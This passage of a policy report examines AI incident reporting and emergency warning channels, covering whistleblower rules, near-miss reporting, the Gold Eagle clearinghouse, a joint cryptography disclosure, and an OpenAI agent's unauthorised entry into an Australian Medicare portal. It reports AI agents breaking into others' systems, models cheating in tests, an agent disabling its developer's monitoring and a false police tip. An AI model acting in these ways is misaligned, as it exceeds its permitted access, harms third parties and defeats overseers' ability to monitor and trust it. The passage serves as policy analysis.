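The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents once per defendant, the total would be about $265,000. A court could also count the people misled, which would produce a far larger sum. The court orders Bonta is seeking matter more because they would force OpenAI to end the alleged practices. Little in the reporting laws does this. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but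 each company writes its own. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

### Should companies report near misses?

Most of the incidents of 2026 were near misses, in that people escaped serious harm. The case for reporting them is that they reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it. Several testing organisations seem to have learned the danger of internet access largely from their own accidents. British ministers are considering a reporting duty that would cover near misses.

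The main objection is that there would be too many reports. If models tried to cheat about as often as they did in the British institute's cyber tests, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would have roughly 1,000 attempts to report, and officials could easily overlook the one that mattered. Companies would also count incidents differently, as they already do. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell whether a developer with 80 incidents has worse models than one with four or just checks for incidents more thoroughly.

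A narrower trigger seems workable. The law could require developers to report whenever a model acts without permission on someone else's computer system. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, the British institute's incident and the Philadelphia tip, but not the many cases of cheating that stay within the test environment. It would also miss an agent that disables its developer's own monitoring, so the law would still need something like California's deception provision, preferably without the requirement to show a higher catastrophic risk.

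Besides reports of individual incidents, SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But the summary can leave out the events that would let an official judge whether the assessment was right.

### Public or confidential reports

California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests because a report may describe trade secrets or a flaw that other attackers could use, and because companies are likely to write more frankly if journalists cannot request the document. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, points out that even state legislators may receive redacted versions.

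The public will instead get an anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the summary may reveal very little. If California received two reports in a year, it might struggle to describe them in detail without identifying the companies. Other developers, which could learn most from the reports, would also have to wait up to a year for the summary.

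It would be better for a developer to publish a short notice once it has contained the damage, with the date, the model and the kind of harm, and give the authorities the rest, including technical details, in confidence. The British institute published an account of its own July incident a week after discovering it, even though some of the systems involved belonged to others, which suggests early publication is often possible. Developers should tell victims before they tell the public, but the two state laws require them to tell a victim only if that victim is also the appropriate authority to receive a 24-hour warning.

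### Protection for people who report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

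The second ground is easier to use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the reporting and publication duties are legally binding, so a company that fails to comply breaks California law and the whistleblower protections apply. An employee who knows that the company hid a reportable incident therefore doesn't have to prove that the incident was dangerous. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

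The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. Neither law would clearly protect someone who reported a near miss that broke no rule. A disclosure to CAISI would count as one to a federal authority, but the list of protected recipients does not include foreign institutes. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

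### Should institutes receive the reports?

The institutes are technically well suited to receive incident reports. Their staff test the same models, can try to reproduce a failure and may recognise it in another company's system. An emergency services office or a financial regulator would probably have to hire or borrow people with those skills.

The argument against this is that most institutes depend on the companies' goodwill. A developer may tell its testers less about embarrassing failures if it expects them to pass the evidence to a prosecutor. The California suit could strengthen that fear, since the incident count OpenAI gave investigators is now part of the case against it. But if the complaint is right, the case also shows the limits of goodwill, because investigators with legal powers heard of about three times as many incidents as the company had chosen to publish.

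American aviation faced a similar problem in 1975, when the Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots to report near misses. Many pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has received the reports instead since 1976. It removes the names and passes on the lessons, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents are still reported to the authorities that investigate them.

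A similar division could work for AI. Developers would have to report harm to a regulator or an emergency authority, which could ask an institute for technical help. They would report near misses to the institute, under a legal promise that prosecutors could not use the report itself as evidence. The promise would have to exclude deliberate concealment, or companies could use it to protect themselves from lawsuits like California's.

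The comparison is imperfect because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, while an institute could hardly disguise which of five companies had lost control of 700 agents. The British parliamentary committee has called for powers to restrict or halt a model. If the government gave those powers to the AI Security Institute itself, companies would have much the same reason to be cautious about reporting as the pilots of 1975.

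## How institutes and companies share information in an emergency

When an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's network, a legal reporting deadline of 15 days, or even 72 hours, is too long. The people who can stop the damage need a warning within hours, before anyone fully understands what happened. Cybersecurity agencies have spent decades building channels for such warnings. The channels between AI developers and safety institutes are newer and are used mostly for testing. None of them has a publicly known duty officer, deadline or rehearsed procedure for emergencies.

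### Who can warn whom

| Channel | Who can start it | What passes through it | Confidentiality | Duty officer, deadline or rehearsal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and institute | Either side | Models, test results, flaws in guardrails | Depends on their agreement | None public |
| Institute and cyber agency | Either side | Incidents, test results, intelligence on threats | Partly classified | None public for institutes; cyber agencies have their own duty staff |
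| Company and company, through the Frontier Model Forum | Any member | Flaws, threats, worrying capabilities | Members only | None public |
| Institute and institute | Either side | Test methods and results | Depends on their agreement | None public |
| Cyber agency and allied cyber agency | Either side | Attacks, flaws, intelligence | Often classified | Long-standing, but mostly secret |
| United States and China | Not public | AI incidents | Not public | None public |

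Developers and institutes already talk often, so an urgent message between them would probably arrive quickly on a working day. Overnight on a weekend, how quickly it arrived might depend on whether an engineer had the right person's phone number.

Institutes can warn their national cyber agency, as Britain's did in July 2026 when it told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about attacks by the institute's own agents. In the autumn, the two bodies were still working out how to respond to a larger incident of this kind. In the United States, the closest thing to a rehearsed procedure comes from the cybersecurity agency CISA, which ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024. In January 2025 it published a playbook with checklists of what to report. Companies don't have to follow it, and CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

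Companies can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous new capabilities. If a company finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, it can tell them before attackers notice. But the forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether members have to share anything, or how soon. The Chinese developers of the best open-weight models are not members.

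The British and American institutes cooperate under an April 2024 memorandum that covers joint tests, staff exchanges and the sharing of information about models' risks. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 just a week after its release. However, neither government has announced an emergency line between them. The International Network has agreed on testing practices but has no public emergency procedure either.

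### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024, the American institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce as its own link to the security agencies. The institute chaired it, and the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services sent experts to jointly test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. Experts at a nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, could recognise a dangerous answer that the institute's staff lacked the clearance to judge.

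The taskforce's present status is unclear. When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, its new list of tasks included work with the same security departments but did not mention the taskforce. The White House's published text of the June 2026 executive order doesn't mention it either, although the order gives several of the same agencies a joint role in testing models. There is little public record of what the taskforce has tested and no sign that it handles emergencies.

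### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The June order, Executive Order 14409, also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days to share information about software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that unnamed open-source software organisations also belong to it and that Anthropic was expected to take part.

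The order gives the clearinghouse these tasks:

1. Coordinate who scans which software, so that teams don't duplicate or disrupt one another's work.
2. Find flaws and confirm that they are real.
3. Decide which flaws need fixing first and coordinate the repairs.
4. Coordinate the distribution of the patches.

Suppose one company's model reports 500 possible flaws in a program that water utilities use, and another company's model reports 300, of which 200 are the same. That leaves 600 different reports. If half are false alarms, the program's maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, have 300 real flaws to fix. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps to confirm flaws before maintainers fix them, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

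The government has not published a formula for the ranking. Security teams normally consider how much damage a flaw could do, how many systems have it and whether attackers already exploit it. On that basis, a moderate flaw that criminals are using today can rank above a severe one that nobody else has found. AI complicates the ranking because a model that can find a flaw may also be able to write the attack within hours.

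Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order them. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts doubted from the start whether Gold Eagle would get flaws fixed, not whether it could find them. If the programme confirmed 1,000 flaws a week and maintainers fixed 200, the backlog would grow by 800 a week. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first, which seems the more realistic aim.

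Companies also have reasons to withhold information. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who warns that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. At the launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the daily work. The Congressional Research Service notes that a collection of such data would attract attackers, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

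CAISI has no named role in Gold Eagle. A year earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats, which would have involved CAISI alongside the Department of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as a similar idea. Gold Eagle also deals with flaws in ordinary software, and the order does not direct developers to use it when an agent gets out of control or a guardrail fails.

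In October President Trump announced another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the plan, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A developer with urgent news therefore has several possible contacts in Washington, and it isn't obvious which to call first.

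### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings were urgent but dangerous to publish. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, says that the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they told the government.

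The public found out in stages:

- 30 November: Anthropic published different research, on a possible weakness in lattices, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The company had first shown this work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.
- 2 December: the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a faster switch.
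- 3 December: the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, as The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports. NIST, which sets American civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement late in the day.
- 5 December: the companies published their joint statement, and the White House circulated it with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

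Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, told journalists that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The channel worked well enough for Britain to reassure its public within a day of the American warning. But there is no public record of when the NCSC or other allies were told, although those allies' banks rely on much the same encryption.

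The public warning went badly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process "messy and confusing". Many people mixed up the secret findings with Anthropic's published work, and experts guessed which algorithms had failed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of these guesses. One expert deduced a likely target from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance, another passed on a tip from a source, and the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. Bitcoin's price plunged. By Saturday, an American official had told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that people did not have to hoard food.

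The American agencies did not say on 2 December whether their warning concerned Anthropic's published research. Whitehouse clarified this a day later, and the companies confirmed it two days after that. If the agencies had clarified it on the first day, they would have prevented a good deal of confusion while telling an attacker almost nothing.

### Secrecy, and what software practice suggests

People who find software flaws usually report them privately to the maker first and publish them after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw while it is still secret, but stops the maker from ignoring it for years.

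Publishing full details after 90 days works poorly for a mathematical weakness, because no single company can patch it. Every bank, browser and phone maker has to change its systems. Britain's target for changing the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and the NCSC did not bring it forward after the discovery. Full publication on that schedule would therefore give attackers several years to exploit the weakness, so the companies had good reason to withhold their methods.

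The reason for secrecy weakens with time, since others can make the same discovery. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately. If there were a 5% chance each month that someone hostile would do the same, the cumulative chance would be about 26% after six months and 71% after two years. The 5% is illustrative, but any steady monthly risk accumulates this way. Secrecy is useful mainly if people use the time to switch, and they need a public warning to do that. The warning can leave out most of the mathematics, but it has to say who should act and how soon.

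The companies also chose to tell their own government before other countries or the public. China made telling the government first compulsory in 2021, when it required companies to report newly discovered software flaws within 48 hours. Later that year, it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, which had reported a serious flaw to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the government. Western security experts worried that the rule would give Chinese intelligence agencies a supply of unpatched flaws. The American disclosure seems to have been voluntary, but it raises a similar concern because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones.

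Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret, but acknowledges that only people with access to classified information can say. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The NSA did warn the public about these weaknesses, which is some evidence that it had not been hiding them, though two companies already knew about them, so the agency could not have counted on keeping them secret.

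Telling allies involves a similar trade-off. Each additional government that knows the details could leak them, but an ally that learns late has less time to prepare. A reasonable compromise would be to give allied cyber agencies the basic warning when American network operators get it, and restrict the mathematics to a few people in each country. Britain may have received something close to this. Countries outside the closest intelligence partnerships have no comparable public assurance.

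### The Australian intrusion

Australia's experience was worse. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, identifies the target as the Medicare Statistics Portal and says the agent opened both public and non-public files.

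The severity of the hack is easy to overstate. In The Jakarta Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes files of the health statistics service, and statistics do not normally identify patients. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, refers to "health care records", which could suggest patients' files.

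On 23 September, 97 days after the intrusion, Albanese told reporters in New York about it. TechSpot says OpenAI took three months to disclose it, so Australia seems to have learned of the intrusion from the company rather than from its own monitoring. The three months are counted from the intrusion, so they include whatever time OpenAI needed to notice it. Albanese criticised the company's response and raised the matter with its chief executive, Sam Altman. By then, Australia was investigating whether agents had breached other government systems, according to Holmes's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. Nine days later, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another case, which OpenAI had also disclosed.

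Evidence can be lost during a delay like this. If an agency deletes its logs after 90 days, the records of 18 June will be gone by 16 September. Investigators would then have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its own agent did.

Secrecy was a weak reason for a developer that knew of the intrusion not to tell the Australian government. A private call would not have helped any attacker, and it would have let the affected agency close the hole and check its other systems. The developer could have called the 24-hour hotline run by Australia's cyber agency.

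The two cases are too different to prove that American companies warn Washington promptly and foreign governments late. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing what their models could do with cryptography, so they were likely to notice a result, while nobody at OpenAI had planned the intrusion. American victims have waited too. The Philadelphia police heard about Claude's false tip after 81 days. Poor monitoring of agents probably explains more of the delay than nationality does. But a foreign government has fewer ways to press an American company for answers, so it has more to gain from an agreed deadline.

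### Warning a rival, and comparing notes afterwards

An incident could also spread from one country to a rival. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining that it was an accident, with details Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The rules of the channel are not public, including who answers, what counts as an incident and how fast the other side has to reply. These details matter because a channel does not ensure a reply. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence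 secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, and China declined the call even though the two militaries had had a hotline since 2008.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to help countries compare incidents afterwards. Its form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and which AI system was involved. If countries used the same form, Australia could tell whether its intrusion resembled one in Canada. But the framework is voluntary, and completing the form doesn't send it to anyone. The form would also be too long to use during an emergency, when a first warning needs perhaps four facts: what is happening, which systems are at risk, what to do now and whom to call.

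### What institutes can add beside the cyber agencies

AI safety institutes played little public role in either case. In the cryptography case, the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director and the NCSC gave the warnings. NIST also made a statement, but it concerned encryption standards, which its AI testing centre does not produce. In Australia, the prime minister made the announcement. Institutes may have helped in private, but no government has credited one with passing on either warning.

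Leaving the warnings to the cyber agencies makes sense because they have secure lines, staff on duty at night and regular contact with the banks and utilities that have to act. An institute that also tried to issue warnings would give companies another number to call and might slow the warnings down.

Institutes are better placed to answer questions about the models. An institute with access to the findings could test how soon other models could find the same weaknesses, which was one of the most useful things to know after the cryptography warning. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on the British institute's cyber tasks. If the gap in mathematics were similar, a model able to repeat the discovery could be free to download well before 2030. This estimate is rough, because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased and cryptography differs from the institute's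 cyber tasks. Still, the estimate would give the NCSC a better basis for its deadlines than any it has made public.

In the Australian case, an institute could have rerun the agent's task in a sealed copy of the portal and tried other companies' models on it. If those models broke in too, every government with a similar website would need a warning. Such a test works only if the developer hands over the agent's records quickly and the cyber agency shares what it knows with the institute. The three could easily agree on both steps in advance and rehearse them once or twice a year.

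An institute could also give its government a second source of information. The NCSC depended on the NSA for news of the cryptographic weaknesses, even though both companies that found them work with the British institute. A direct warning from the companies would let Britain form its own view sooner. But the White House's request in September kept new American models from the institute for 17 days, which suggests that Washington could block such warnings too.
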